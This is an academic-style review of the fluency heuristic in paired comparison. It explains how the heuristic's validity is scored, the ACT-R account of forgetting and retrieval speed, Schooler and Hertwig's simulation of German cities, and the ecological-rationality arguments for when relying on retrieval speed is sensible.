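# The fluency heuristic in paired comparison: why a choice rule close to chance can still be rational

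## What the fluency heuristic says and how its accuracy is scored

The fluency heuristic is a rule of thumb for judging which of two things is larger, richer or more successful by choosing the one whose name comes to mind faster. People can use it when they have heard of both but do not know the answer. Psychologists study it as part of bounded rationality, the study of how people with limited time and knowledge reach decisions. Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig gave the rule its present form in 2005. In most of the sets of cities, companies and people that researchers have tested, it gives the right answer in about 55 to 67 per cent of the cases it covers, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the debate is about whether relying on such a weak rule can be rational. Its defenders appeal to ecological rationality, the view that a strategy is rational to the degree that it fits the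 environment in which a person uses it.

Suppose a student in Berlin is asked whether San Francisco or San Antonio has more inhabitants. The student has heard of both cities, has never seen a population figure for either, and recognises the name "San Francisco" a moment sooner. A student who follows the fluency heuristic will therefore answer San Francisco. This is wrong, because San Antonio has more people within its city limits, and a rule whose accuracy is close to chance will produce many such errors.

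Researchers call this kind of task a paired comparison, and they call the quantity being compared, here population, the criterion. Retrieval fluency is how easily and quickly a person retrieves an object's name from memory. In *Fluency Heuristic*, Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008) use these terms to restate the 2005 rule: if a person recognises both objects and retrieves one more fluently, the person infers that this one has the higher value on the criterion. They assume for simplicity that fluency and the criterion rise together. If obscure objects scored higher on some criterion, fluency would be just as useful, but a person would have to choose the object whose name came to mind more slowly.

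The fluency heuristic bases the inference on speed alone, a point that Pohl, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016) emphasize in *The limited use of the fluency heuristic*. A student who also takes into account that one of the cities has an international airport is no longer following the heuristic, even if the answer is the same.

### Neither, one or both

A person facing two names may recognise neither of them, and then has nothing to go on and must guess.

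The recognition heuristic, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) proposed in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, applies when a person recognises exactly one of the two objects. The person infers that the recognised object has the higher criterion value. This rule uses partial ignorance as information, so someone who had heard of every city in the set could never use it.

If the person recognises both, recognition no longer separates them. The fluency heuristic is one way to go on from there. The other is to use facts about the objects. Take-the-best, a rule from Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, is an example: go through the facts one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decide by the first that favours one object over the other. So the fluency heuristic has a rival in many of the pairs it covers. It has none when a person has merely recognised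 both names, meaning that the person knows nothing further about either object. (A person who simply knows both populations needs no rule at all.)

Hertwig and colleagues wrote their rule in if–then form so that a computer program could run it. They concede that this does not settle which conditions must hold before a person will use it. One condition may be that the person has no other knowledge to go on.

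### Putting a number on fluency

Hertwig and colleagues measured recognition latency, the time a person takes to say that a name is familiar, because nobody can time retrieval from memory directly. Their participants saw names one at a time on a screen and pressed one key if they had heard of the object and another if they had not, as quickly and accurately as they could. The computer recorded the time from the appearance of the name to the keystroke. Recognising a name requires retrieving its record from memory, so faster retrieval should shorten the latency. People tend to retrieve a name more quickly the more often they have encountered it.

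But a latency of 850 milliseconds also includes the time it takes to read the name, decide whether it is familiar and move a finger. Hertwig and colleagues warn that these components could obscure the one of interest. They excluded eight companies and four musicians whose names were too long, such as "Bob Seger and the Silver Bullet Band", and found no correlation between the number of letters in a name and the criterion. If the biggest companies had had the shortest names, reading time alone would have made the rule look accurate. Delays unrelated to the criterion instead lower the rule's measured accuracy towards chance.

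Pohl and colleagues point out that every empirical study of the heuristic up to 2016 used recognition speed in this way, and they have some reservations about it. Other fluency researchers time how long people take to name a word, or to decide whether a string of letters is a word. These measures need not agree with one another, or with how easy the task feels. Pohl and colleagues still think recognition speed is a plausible proxy for fluency in their own experiments, where they neither made some names harder to read nor primed their meanings.

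Latency also depends on when the experimenter measures it. Pohl and colleagues compared 17 data sets in which some participants took the recognition test before the paired comparisons and others took it afterwards, when they had already seen all the names. Latencies averaged 219 ms shorter in the second group, and the average gap between two recognised names shrank from 404 to 335 ms. Even so, most gaps were still large enough for the rule to apply.

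A person can follow the rule only if they notice which name they recognized faster. Schooler and Hertwig set the smallest noticeable difference at 100 ms, based on a 1984 review in which Paul Fraisse concluded that people perceive anything shorter as instantaneous. Schooler and Hertwig assumed that people guess when the difference is below this limit.

Hertwig and colleagues tested the assumption with 120 students. Each student saw two names in succession, indicated for each whether it was familiar, and then saw both together and said which of the two judgments had come faster. The analysis excluded the half who did the tasks in reverse order, because seeing the names beforehand would have distorted their latencies. When the latencies differed by less than 100 ms, students picked the faster one 53 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Above 100 ms the median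 was 76 per cent, and above 700 ms the average reached 86 per cent or more. Accuracy therefore rises gradually with the difference in latency, and the 100 ms limit is a convenient cutoff. Hertwig and colleagues report that their results do not depend on its exact value.

Independent evidence suggests that people respond more to differences in fluency than to its level. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013), in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, treat fluency as a cue to properties that people cannot observe directly, such as the fame of a name or the truth of a statement. They describe an experiment by Dechêne and colleagues in which people rated the truth of statements. People usually rate repeated statements as truer, but in this experiment the effect appeared only when the list mixed repeated statements with new ones, not when all the statements were repeated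 or all were new. A paired comparison can provide the same kind of contrast with only two items.

### Right, wrong and not applicable

To score the heuristic, a researcher takes one person's latencies, forms all the pairs of objects that the person recognised, and drops those in which the latencies differ by less than 100 ms. In each remaining pair the object with the shorter latency is the heuristic's answer. Let R be the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. Fluency validity is then

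v = R / (R + W).

An invented example with four cities shows the procedure. A person recognises city A in 620 ms, B in 690, C in 850 and D in 1,100. Their populations are 900,000 for A, 400,000 for B, 600,000 for C and 500,000 for D.

| Pair | Gap in latency | Faster name | Larger city | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 ms | too close to tell | A | dropped |
| A and C | 230 ms | A | A | right |
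| A and D | 480 ms | A | A | right |
| B and C | 160 ms | B | C | wrong |
| B and D | 410 ms | B | D | wrong |
| C and D | 250 ms | C | C | right |

Three of the five inferences are right, so v = 3/5 = .60. Both errors come from City B, which is the smallest of the four but has a name that comes to mind quickly, as might happen with a small city that has a famous university.

The benchmark is .50, because a person who tossed a coin for each of these pairs could expect to be right in half of them. A validity below .50 would mean that the slower names tended to belong to the larger cities. Hertwig and colleagues note that validity is linearly related to Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. Gamma is (R − W)/(R + W), which equals 2v − 1, so a validity of .60 corresponds to a gamma of .20, a weak association on a scale from −1 to 1. With only five pairs,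 a validity of .60 is no evidence of any association, because guessing by coin toss would get three or more right half the time. Actual studies use far more pairs. In one of Hertwig and colleagues' experiments, 80 students each judged 156 pairs.

Applicability is the share of all pairs for which a rule yields an answer, which validity does not measure. If the example also includes two cities the person has never heard of, E and F, the six cities make 15 pairs. The person recognises both cities in six pairs, only one in eight, and neither in one. The recognition heuristic applies to the eight pairs with one recognised city, so its applicability is 8/15, or .53. The fluency heuristic applies to five of the six pairs with two recognised cities, all except A and B, so its applicability is 5/15, or .33. It would apply to fewer pairs if the person recognised fewer of the cities.

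Hertwig and colleagues tested students in Berlin and found applicabilities in this range: .23 for American cities, .30 for German companies and .33 for music artists. They add that applicability would have been far higher for German cities, but the students would often have known the populations, which would have made a test of the heuristic pointless.

Unlike these two measures, accordance depends on a person's actual choices. It is the share of those choices that match the rule's predictions, whatever caused them. Suppose the person in the example chooses A over C, A over D, C over B, B over D, and C over D. In four of the five choices, the person picks the faster name, so accordance is .80. Four of the five are also correct, though not the same four, so the person's accuracy is also .80. The heuristic's validity is still .60.

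A person can have several reasons for choosing the more quickly recognised object, including its speed, so an accordance of .80 does not show that they relied on speed in 80 per cent of the pairs. Pohl and colleagues object to accordance for this reason. Someone who knew all four populations and ignored speed would choose the larger city every time and still agree with the heuristic in three pairs out of five. Strictly, use is the share of applicable pairs in which retrieval speed alone produced the choice. Researchers cannot count these pairs, so they have to estimate the share with a model that separates speed from the other reasons.

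Hertwig and colleagues offer a partial correction, which is to ask how much accordance would arise by coincidence. A person who ignores fluency and is right with probability *acc* can agree with the heuristic in two ways, by both picking the larger object or by both picking the smaller. The expected agreement is

acc × v + (1 − acc) × (1 − v).

With an accuracy of .70 and a validity of .60, this comes to .42 + .12 = .54, so the baseline for accordance is slightly above .50. The calculation treats the person's successes as independent of the heuristic's. They may well not be, because people often know something about the cities whose names come to mind quickly, and in that case the baseline should be higher still.

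Two other measures have the same form as fluency validity. Recognition validity is the share of pairs that the recognition heuristic gets right, among those to which it applies. Knowledge validity is the share of pairs that a person gets right by using facts about the objects when both are familiar. Fluency validity should be compared with knowledge validity if the person has any facts to use, and with a coin toss only if they have none.

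### Earlier fluency heuristics, and availability

The term "fluency heuristic" is older than Schooler and Hertwig's rule. In research on recognition memory, Larry Jacoby and Mark Dallas argued in 1981 that people can take the ease of processing a word as a sign that they have encountered it before. *Judgment Heuristics and Recognition Memory*, a paper from 2000, calls such attributions quite reasonable, because people process things they have already encountered more fluently than new ones. Whittlesea (1993), in *Illusions of Familiarity*, used the term for this kind of inference and found that it influenced feelings about how recent, long or pleasant a past event was. Fluent processing could also make a thing feel familiar to people who had never encountered it. In all these cases, people use fluency to infer something about their own past. Schooler and Hertwig's rule instead uses the fluency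 of names a person already recognises to infer something about the world, such as the size of a city.

The other ancestor is the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, defined as estimating how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. For example, one may judge the divorce rate in a town by recalling divorces among one's acquaintances. In their best-known study, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people favoured first place for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

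The availability and fluency heuristics differ in what a person retrieves. To judge the risk of heart attack by availability, a person tries to recall people who have had one. Under the fluency heuristic, the person recalls no cases and relies only on how fast they recognise the term "heart attack". Hertwig and colleagues admit that this distinction depends on how broadly availability is defined. If the definition includes retrieving the category's name, the two heuristics coincide, and Schooler and Hertwig had already written in 2005 that they would not object to calling theirs availability. They saw it as a version of availability that ties ease of retrieval to the structure of the environment. Tversky and Kahneman had called availability a valid clue to frequency in general, since frequent events are usually easier to recall. Many later studies nonetheless looked for circumstances in which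 it misleads people, and when Hertwig and colleagues began their experiments, they found hardly any systematic work on how often retrieval fluency leads to the right answer.

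## Why names met more often are retrieved faster

How quickly a person retrieves the name "San Francisco" is linked to the city's population only indirectly, through what Schooler, Hertwig and Herzog (2012), in *How Smart Forgetting Helps Heuristic Inference*, call a chain of correlations. Newspapers and acquaintances mention large cities more often than small ones. Each mention strengthens a person's memory of the name, and people retrieve stronger memories faster. Someone who chooses the name they retrieve faster is therefore probably choosing the one they have met more often, usually without realising it.

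Schooler, in *How Forgetting Aids Homo Ignorans*, illustrates the link between population and mentions with three South African cities. Google returned 127 million results for Cape Town, 90 million for Durban and 4.2 million for Tembisa. In the figures Schooler used, Cape Town has 3.4 million inhabitants, Durban 3.1 million and Tembisa 500,000, so the order is the same. Three cities picked as an illustration are not evidence, of course, and a longer list would include some small places with far more mentions than their size warrants. (A cathedral or a football club can do that.)

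Each step from population to retrieval speed loses information. Suppose, for illustration, that population correlates .8 with mentions, mentions correlate .8 with strength of memory, and strength correlates .8 with retrieval speed, and that each quantity affects only the next. Population then correlates with speed at .8 × .8 × .8 = .51. If all the quantities follow normal distributions, a person who always picks the name retrieved faster will be right in only about 67 per cent of pairs, even though the correlation at each step is strong.

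Large cities may get more mentions in newspapers and conversation. To explain why mentions would make a name faster to retrieve, Schooler and Hertwig rely on an account of memory that starts from forgetting.

### Forgetting and the chance of needing something again

In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), Anderson and Schooler asked why memories fade as they do. People store far too many memories to keep all of them ready for use, and considering an irrelevant one takes time and effort. Let C be that time and effort, G the gain from finding the right memory, and p the probability that the person needs a particular memory now. It is then efficient to consider the memories most likely to be needed first and to stop once C exceeds pG. Schooler and colleagues point out that a word processor does something similar when it lists recently opened files, because people tend to reopen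 the files they used last.

If memory works like this, the things a person is more likely to need should be easier to retrieve. Nobody can record every demand on a person's memory, so Anderson and Schooler used three partial records: the words in *New York Times* headlines on 730 days in 1986 and 1987, the words people spoke to young children, and the senders of the e-mails Anderson received between March 1985 and December 1989. Headlines place demands on memory because a reader has to retrieve the meaning of each word. In each record, they took stretches of 100 days (or 100 utterances) and looked at how well an item's history predicted whether it would appear on the next day (or in the next utterance).

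Past frequency predicted very well whether a word or sender would appear again. In the headlines, a word's chance of appearing on day 101 matched the share of the previous 100 days on which it had appeared. "Reagan" had appeared on 52 of those days, and words that had appeared that often had roughly an even chance of appearing again. The chance of reappearing was 76 per cent of the past share for words in speech to children and 90 per cent for e-mail senders, because new words and senders kept arriving.

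The time since an item's last appearance mattered too. The odds of a new appearance fell as a power function of the delay t, in proportion to t^−b, where b was .73 for headlines, .77 for speech and .83 for e-mail. The curve fitted to the headlines gives a word that appeared the day before about a 12 per cent chance of appearing again, and a word last seen ten days earlier less than 3 per cent. After that the decline is slow, because the delay must double to cut the odds by another 40 per cent. An exponential decline, like radioactive decay, would cut the odds by the same fraction every day.

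Human forgetting also follows a power function. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published measurements of how much effort he saved when relearning lists of nonsense syllables after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Anderson and Schooler show that a power function fits these data closely and an exponential function does not.

The exponent for Ebbinghaus's data is only .126, so doubling the delay reduced his savings by about 8 per cent. Anderson and Schooler do not count this as a mismatch, because on their theory a power function in the odds of need produces a power function in performance, but the two exponents can differ. The theory is therefore easier to satisfy, since only the shapes of the functions have to agree.

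Spacing allows a more demanding comparison. Anderson and Schooler selected headline words that appeared exactly twice in 100 days. When the two appearances were close together, the odds of a third fell steeply with time, with an exponent of .49. When they were far apart, the odds fell more slowly, with an exponent of .20. Memory experiments produce the same pattern. People who cram do well on an immediate test but forget quickly, while people who spread out their study remember for longer. This match seems less likely to be accidental than a match on a single declining curve.

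Anderson and Schooler believe that memory is structured the way it is because of how the environment is structured. They concede that someone could still consider the parallel an accident, since they compared two sets of curves and manipulated neither. Either way, the fluency heuristic can work as long as the strength of a memory reflects how often a person has met the name.

### From mentions to activation

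Schooler and Hertwig needed an equation for the strength of a memory, and they took it from ACT-R. ACT-R, short for Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational, is a theory of cognition that Anderson and others have worked out in enough detail to run as a computer program. The program stores each name as a record and gives the record an activation, a number that governs whether and how fast it can retrieve the name. The part of activation that comes from past encounters is

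B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d).

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times since each of n encounters with the name, and d is the rate of decay. Researchers usually set d to .5, a value that has fitted many kinds of behavioural data. With the minus sign in the exponent, a larger d means faster forgetting. (Schooler and Hertwig include the sign in d itself and so give the rate as −.50.)

Schooler and Hertwig give the example of a person who came across the name Seattle 710, 430 and 219 days ago. Raising each number to the power −.5 (one over its square root) gives .038, .048 and .068. The sum is .153, and its natural logarithm is −1.875, which they report as −1.87. The oldest encounter still contributes more than half as much as the most recent one, although it is more than three times as old.

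The value −1.87 is meaningful only in comparison with the activation of other names, because its size and sign depend on whether one counts in days or seconds. If the person had met the name twice on each of those days, the sum would double and activation would rise by ln 2, or .69. A single mention yesterday would raise activation more, to .14, because it would add 1 to the sum, over six times as much as the three older encounters together. A small town in yesterday's news can therefore come to mind faster than a large city.

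For names that people meet at a steady rate over a long period, the sum has a simple approximation, which Link, Marewski and Schooler (2016), in *An Ecological Model of Memory and Inferences*, use:

B ≈ ln(n / (1 − d)) − d ln L,

where L is the time since the first encounter. If a person has known two names for equally long, everything except the number of encounters cancels, and the difference in activation is ln(n₁/n₂). Activation then reflects relative frequency and nothing else.

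The equation for B simplifies even what Anderson and Schooler found. With a single decay rate, an older encounter always contributes less than a newer one, so spreading encounters further into the past can never help, and the equation cannot produce the spacing effect. Anderson and Schooler's 1991 model reproduced the effect by letting an encounter decay faster when it came soon after another.

### From activation to speed

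ACT-R adds to B a term for the current context, since a conversation about airports makes "Frankfurt" easier to retrieve. When the context favours neither name, total activation A is the same as B. Retrieval time is then

T = F·e^−A,

where F is a constant that converts activation into seconds. Putting the two equations together gives T = F / (t₁^−d + … + tₙ^−d). Retrieval time is inversely proportional to the sum over past encounters, so a name that a person has met twice as often, at the same dates, takes half as long to retrieve.

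Anderson and Schooler offer a reason to expect this kind of relation. If memory searches its records in order of how likely the person is to need them, the time it takes to reach a record is proportional to the number of records with better odds. In many collections, such as words ordered by frequency or firms ordered by size, a few items have very high values and most have very low ones. The number of items with value x is often roughly proportional to x^−2. If the odds of needing a memory follow the same distribution, the number of records with odds above q is proportional to 1/q, so a record with twice the odds takes half the time to reach. They add that the argument does not depend on a literal search one record at a time, because a process that works on many records at once can have the same result.

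A person has no access to any of these quantities. Gaissmaier, Schooler and Mata (2008) write in *An ecological perspective to cognitive limits* that people presumably cannot base a decision on the state of the neurons in their hippocampus. They can notice only whether a name comes to mind and how long it takes. The recognition and fluency heuristics therefore use frequency indirectly.

Link and colleagues tested in people how mentions affect memory and how memory affects speed, using facts about cities instead of bare names. They asked 128 people in Lausanne whether they could remember hearing that a particular European city had, for example, an airport or a cathedral. They measured exposure by counting the English Wikipedia pages that mentioned both the city and the feature. They left out Swiss cities, because the participants knew those from personal experience. After fitting the model's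 constants to these answers, they used it to predict the answers of 73 other people.

The predicted chance of retrieving a fact correlated .72 with the share of people who said they remembered it. For response times the correlation was .34, down from .62 in the group that Link and colleagues had used to fit the model. Some of this weakness must be noise, because the times for obscure facts come from only a few people each. Even so, the number of mentions was a much better predictor of whether something came to mind than of how fast it did, which is the less favourable result for a rule based on speed.

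### Why some forgetting helps

The retrieval-time equation gives the difference in activation needed for the retrieval times of two names to differ by a noticeable 100 ms. For names with times T₁ and T₂, the constant F cancels and the difference in activation is ln(T₂/T₁). This is ln 1.5, or .40, for times of 200 and 300 ms, and ln 3, or 1.1, for times of 50 and 150 ms. For the slower, weaker memories, less than half the difference in activation is therefore enough. If names are met at a steady rate, the person must have encountered one of the weaker names 1.5 times as often as the other, compared with three times as often for the stronger names.

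Forgetting moves memories into the range of slower retrieval times. Schooler and colleagues match a retrieval time of 200 ms with an activation of 1.99, which makes F a little under 1.5 seconds. Suppose that over 1,000 days a person has met one name every fifth day and another every tenth day.

| | Name met 200 times | Name met 100 times | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval time without forgetting (d = 0) | 7 ms | 15 ms | too small to notice |
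| Retrieval time with the usual forgetting (d = .5) | 120 ms | 250 ms | noticeable |

Without forgetting, every encounter counts as 1 forever, so the sums are 200 and 100, and both names come to mind almost instantly. With d at .5, the sums shrink to about 12 and 6. Their ratio hardly changes, but it now corresponds to a difference in retrieval time that a person can notice.

Stronger forgetting would stretch the times further, but it would also remove names from memory. In ACT-R the probability of retrieving a record is

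P = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − τ)/s),

where τ is a threshold and s the amount of random noise. A record whose activation equals the threshold has an even chance of retrieval, and one far below it has almost none. When one of the two names drops out, the fluency heuristic no longer applies to the pair.

Because noise makes activation fluctuate from moment to moment, a person retrieves a weak memory only when its activation happens to be higher than usual. Link and colleagues show that predicted response times therefore level off among the weakest memories. Two names that both barely clear the threshold will take about equally long to retrieve, even if one has higher activation on average.

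Forgetting helps the recognition heuristic for a different reason, which Schooler explains with the South African cities. Suppose that each year a person comes across each name once for every million Google results: 127 times for Cape Town, 90 for Durban and 4 for Tembisa. The person recognises any name with an activation above 1.5. In a simplified equation without forgetting, activation is the logarithm of the number of mentions. After one year Tembisa has an activation of ln 4, or 1.4, so the person does not recognise it. After two years it has ln 8, or 2.1, so the person recognises all three cities and can no longer use the recognition heuristic to choose between any two of them. With a decay rate of .2 and 90 days since the last mention, Tembisa's activation would fall to 1.2. The person would again not recognise it, and would correctly infer that the other two cities are larger.

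### The simulation of 83 German cities

In 2005 Schooler and Hertwig tested these ideas by simulating what an American newspaper reader might know about 83 German cities. They built artificial environments in which the chance of meeting a city's name on each simulated day was proportional to the number of times the *Chicago Tribune* had mentioned it. The program calculated each name's activation from the resulting history of encounters. They then fitted the equation for retrieval probability to the share of University of Chicago students who had recognised each city in Goldstein and Gigerenzer's research.

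The program used this simulated memory to infer which city in each pair was larger. One version used only the recognition heuristic and guessed whenever that rule did not apply. The other also used the fluency heuristic, with the 100 ms limit.

Recognition validity was .82 and fluency validity was .61, which is within the range researchers have since measured in people. Overall, the version with recognition alone was right in 61.3 per cent of pairs, and adding fluency raised this to 62.1 per cent. An improvement of 0.8 percentage points seems small for a second rule.

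Adding the fluency heuristic improved overall accuracy by only 0.8 points because the program recognised both cities in just 5.5 per cent of the pairs. A validity of .61 is 11 points better than guessing, and 11 points in 5.5 per cent of pairs comes to about 0.6 points overall, close to the difference that Schooler and Hertwig found. Their other figures imply that the program recognised exactly one city in roughly 35 per cent of pairs and neither in roughly 60 per cent, where both versions had to guess. The small gain therefore mostly reflects how little Chicago students knew about German cities. Among the ten largest cities, where the program recognised both names much more often, the heuristic improved accuracy by five points.

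Schooler and Hertwig also calculated that always choosing the city with more mentions in the *Tribune* gives the right answer in 76.5 per cent of pairs. This is the ceiling for any rule that uses only those counts, even with perfect memory. In the remaining 23.5 per cent, the newspaper mentioned the smaller city more often or the two equally often. Most of the further loss, from 76.5 to 62.1 per cent, comes from names the program could not retrieve.

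To see what forgetting contributes, Schooler and Hertwig varied the decay rate, d, from 0 to 1 in steps of .01. With no forgetting, the recognition heuristic alone was right in 56 per cent of pairs. Its accuracy peaked at 63.3 per cent at d = .34 and stayed above 60 per cent at every rate from .13 to .56. That range includes .5, the usual value, which memory researchers had settled on for other purposes. As d approached 1, the program forgot most of the cities and accuracy fell back towards chance.

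Recognition validity kept rising up to d = 1, because only the most frequently mentioned cities were still recognized after heavy forgetting. Applicability was highest at d = .28. The best overall forgetting rate is a compromise between the two and is close to .28.

The curve for the version with fluency had much the same shape and ran slightly higher. But as forgetting increased, the program recognised both names in fewer and fewer pairs, so it had fewer chances to use the fluency heuristic. Forgetting also makes differences in retrieval speed easier to notice, which may outweigh this loss. Near the usual decay rate, the program used fluency so rarely that the overall curve is little guide to this trade-off. The equation for retrieval time gives a better reason to think that forgetting helps the rule.

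### How much depends on the model

All these percentages come from a computer simulation. Schooler and Hertwig based it partly on the students' recognition rates but did not fit it to anyone's retrieval times. They took the decay rate and the retrieval-time equation from earlier work with ACT-R, and they assumed the 100 ms limit. If real retrieval times follow activation as loosely as they did in Lausanne, the simulation overstates how informative speed is.

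The simulated environment was also simpler than a real newspaper, because each city had a fixed chance of appearing on any given day. In Anderson and Schooler's headlines, mentions come in bursts. A small town can be in the news for two weeks because of a flood or a trial and then go unmentioned for years. Such bursts would temporarily speed up retrieval of the wrong names, an error that the simulation largely leaves out.

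Memory researchers also dispute how the program treats recognition. The program either retrieves a name or has no information to use. On the rival view, recognition is graded, and a name too weak to count as recognised may still feel slightly familiar. If so, people might do a little better than guess in the many pairs where the program recognised neither city. Schooler and Hertwig reran the simulation with a graded memory and still concluded that forgetting helps. Gaissmaier and colleagues expect the main findings to hold for any reasonable model of memory and name several that researchers could try, including REM and MINERVA-DM. This is a prediction, but a plausible one, because the argument depends on little more than a memory that weakens with time and a retrieval time that changes more steeply when memory is weak.

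Schooler and colleagues suspect that forgetting came first and that people, through evolution or learning, came to use rules that exploit it, such as the fluency heuristic. They doubt that people forget at the rate they do because it makes such rules work. Memory serves many purposes, and they see no reason to suppose that evolution tuned forgetting to one of them. If people forgot in a different way, they might have come to use different rules.

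## The case for the heuristic: a cheap cue for a narrow set of choices

When people read two familiar city names, such as San Francisco and San Antonio, they retrieve each from memory, and each retrieval takes some time. Hertwig and colleagues base their defence of the fluency heuristic on this. They describe retrieval fluency as an automatic by-product of retrieval, so choosing by it takes almost no effort beyond reading the question. Suppose the name retrieved faster belongs to the larger city in 60 per cent of pairs. A person who knows nothing else about either city could otherwise only guess, and it would be odd to give up ten percentage points of accuracy to avoid a comparison that takes so little effort.

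### What a person saves by using speed

Deciding by facts takes more work. A person using take-the-best has to recall whether each city has an airport or a university, and needs some idea of which fact better predicts population. This knowledge helps only with cities, not with comparing the record sales of two musicians, whereas retrieval speed is available for any two familiar names. Hertwig and colleagues looked at cities, companies, musicians, athletes and billionaires, and a person could apply the fluency heuristic to all five.

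Because the fluency heuristic uses a single cue, it doesn't require working out which facts to consult first. Katsikopoulos (2010) uses this point to answer the worry that simple rules hide a massive effort in that step. The memory processes that produce the cue may be complex, but they run automatically.

Hertwig and colleagues trace the idea that the mind keeps track of frequencies back to David Hume. Hume thought that a person who had seen 10,000 cases on one side and 10,001 on the other would favour the second. Hertwig and colleagues think people are far less sensitive than that. The fluency heuristic only requires a person to notice which name came to mind first, without counting anything or even knowing that frequency matters.

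People already seem to pay attention to ease of retrieval, in which case the heuristic requires no special skill. Hertwig and colleagues cite studies in which ease of retrieval influenced how sure eyewitnesses were of their memories, how well people expected to remember something later, and how confident they were in their general knowledge.

Hertwig and colleagues say that recognition arrives before other knowledge has been retrieved. The fluency cue comes slightly later than recognition, because a person needs two retrievals to compare their speeds. It should still usually come before any facts, because a person normally has to recognise the name San Francisco before recalling anything about the city.

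People also misjudge which name came first. Even with a noticeable gap, the median student in Hertwig and colleagues' test correctly identified the faster name only 76 per cent of the time. If such mistakes were equally common whether the faster name was the right city or the wrong one, a validity of .60 would yield an accuracy of .60 × .76 + .40 × .24 = .55. The real loss is probably smaller, because mistakes are more common when the gap is small, and Pohl and colleagues note that speed is a less valid cue in those pairs.

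A person must also know whether faster retrieval indicates a higher or lower value on the criterion. Retrieval speed is linked to the criterion because both correlate with how often an object is mentioned, but this doesn't explain how a person learns of the link. Presumably most people have a general idea that large and successful things get talked about, and for many quantities that is enough.

### One tool among several

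Hertwig and colleagues recommend the heuristic for only some pairs of recognised objects. "Heuristics are not all-purpose inferential tools," they write. They think each one applies only in limited circumstances, which researchers should ideally be able to define.

This is the usual position in research on fast and frugal heuristics, rules that need little information and few steps. Marewski, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Five Principles for Studying People's Use of Heuristics*, describe the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of such rules. Each rule suits particular regularities in the environment and uses a basic mental capacity, which for the fluency heuristic is memory.

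Ecological rationality depends on how well a rule fits its environment, so defenders of the fluency heuristic can concede that it would be a poor choice in many situations. A Berlin student comparing two German cities should use what they know, but may do best to choose the name they recognise faster when comparing two American cities they have only heard of. Hertwig et al. (2022) argue that a theory of rationality has to account for the environment to which the mind adapts as well as for how the mind processes information. On this view, whether the fluency heuristic is rational depends on where a person uses it and what else they know.

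Ignoring relevant information is not always a mistake. Pachur (2011), in *The limited value of precise tests of the recognition heuristic*, cites work by Davis-Stober, Dana and Budescu showing that relying on one cue can be the optimal strategy when the available cues correlate with one another. Cues about cities do correlate. A city that people recognise is more likely to have a university and an international airport, so checking for these adds less than one might expect.

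Pachur makes this point about recognition, and it applies only partly to fluency. A person who relies on one cue and ignores the rest should use a good one, and fluency was a much weaker cue than recognition in Schooler and Hertwig's simulation. When a person knows a fact with a validity of, say, .75, the argument favours using the fact and ignoring retrieval speed.

The ecological argument also requires its defenders to specify beforehand the pairs in which people should, and do, choose by retrieval speed. If they picked the pairs after seeing where the heuristic succeeds, the argument would prove very little, because almost any rule fits some environment.

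### Where memory leaves room for the rule

In *Cognitive niches* (2011), Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler proposed a way to identify these pairs. A strategy's cognitive niche is the set of situations in which a person can apply it. They argue that a person's memory, which reflects the environment, limits which strategies are available in any given situation. Much of the choice between strategies is therefore settled before the person weighs anything up. For example, someone who recognises only one of two cities cannot use the fluency heuristic, and someone who recalls no facts about either cannot use take-the-best.

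The ACT-R equations show how this could work for two recognised names. The table covers four hypothetical cities that a person has come across at a steady rate over 1,000 days, with the usual rate of forgetting. Every tenth encounter also mentions a particular fact about the city. For the chance of recalling that fact, the table uses the threshold (0) and noise (.83) from Link and colleagues' model.

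| City | Encounters with the name | Time to retrieve the name | Chance of recalling the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 800 | 30 ms | 86% |
| Q | 400 | 60 ms | 73% |
| R | 100 | 250 ms | 30% |
| S | 50 | 510 ms | 14% |

P and Q are both famous cities. The person has come across P twice as often as Q, but the retrieval times for the two differ by only 30 ms, which is too little to notice, so the fluency heuristic does not apply. The person hardly needs it, because the chance of recalling the fact about neither city is only about 4 per cent.

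P and S differ by 480 ms, which is easy to notice. But such a large gap usually means one of the cities is famous, and the person will probably know something about it. That knowledge will often favour the same city as speed does.

For R and S, by contrast, the gap is 260 ms, and in about 60 per cent of cases the person recalls the fact about neither city. They would recognise even the name of S in nearly four cases out of five, because they have met the name ten times as often as the fact. In pairs like this, the person often has only a noticeable difference in speed to guide the choice.

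The numbers are invented, but Pachur, citing *Cognitive niches*, reports a strong real-world correlation between how fluently people retrieve a name and whether they know anything further about the object. Link and colleagues found a complementary pattern when they simulated take-the-best with 10,000 simulated people comparing 88 European cities, sorted into 22 groups by how often Wikipedia mentioned them. Take-the-best was least likely to produce an answer when both cities were rarely mentioned, and when it did, the simulated person first had to go through several facts. As the cities became better known, it produced answers more often and after fewer facts.

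Take-the-best therefore tends to fail among the obscure cities where the fluency heuristic has the least competition. Neither rule helps much when both cities are mentioned about equally often. Link and colleagues found that take-the-best was inaccurate for such pairs, and two equally obscure names also tend to take about equally long to retrieve.

The other part of the mechanism, that gaps between famous names are too small to notice, seems to matter less in practice. In the 17 data sets that Pohl and colleagues compared, recognition latencies differed by more than 100 ms in 80 per cent of the pairs of recognised objects. The share was still 76 per cent when participants took the recognition test after the comparisons. Gaps too small to notice therefore rule out at most about a quarter of these pairs, so people's knowledge must account for much of the narrowing. Measured latencies may somewhat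 exaggerate the share of noticeable gaps, because they also include variation in reading and keystroke times.

Marewski had already developed the idea in a doctoral dissertation, *Ecologically rational strategy selection* (2010), which proposed "non-overlapping cognitive niches" as a hypothesis and examined it with four simulations and nine experiments. The first simulation calibrated an ACT-R model to predict what people would retrieve from memory, and the second used the model to test hypotheses about the niches. The other two simulations and six of the experiments investigated when a person using the fluency heuristic would be accurate. The last three experiments tested whether accuracy, effort and time determine which strategy people select.

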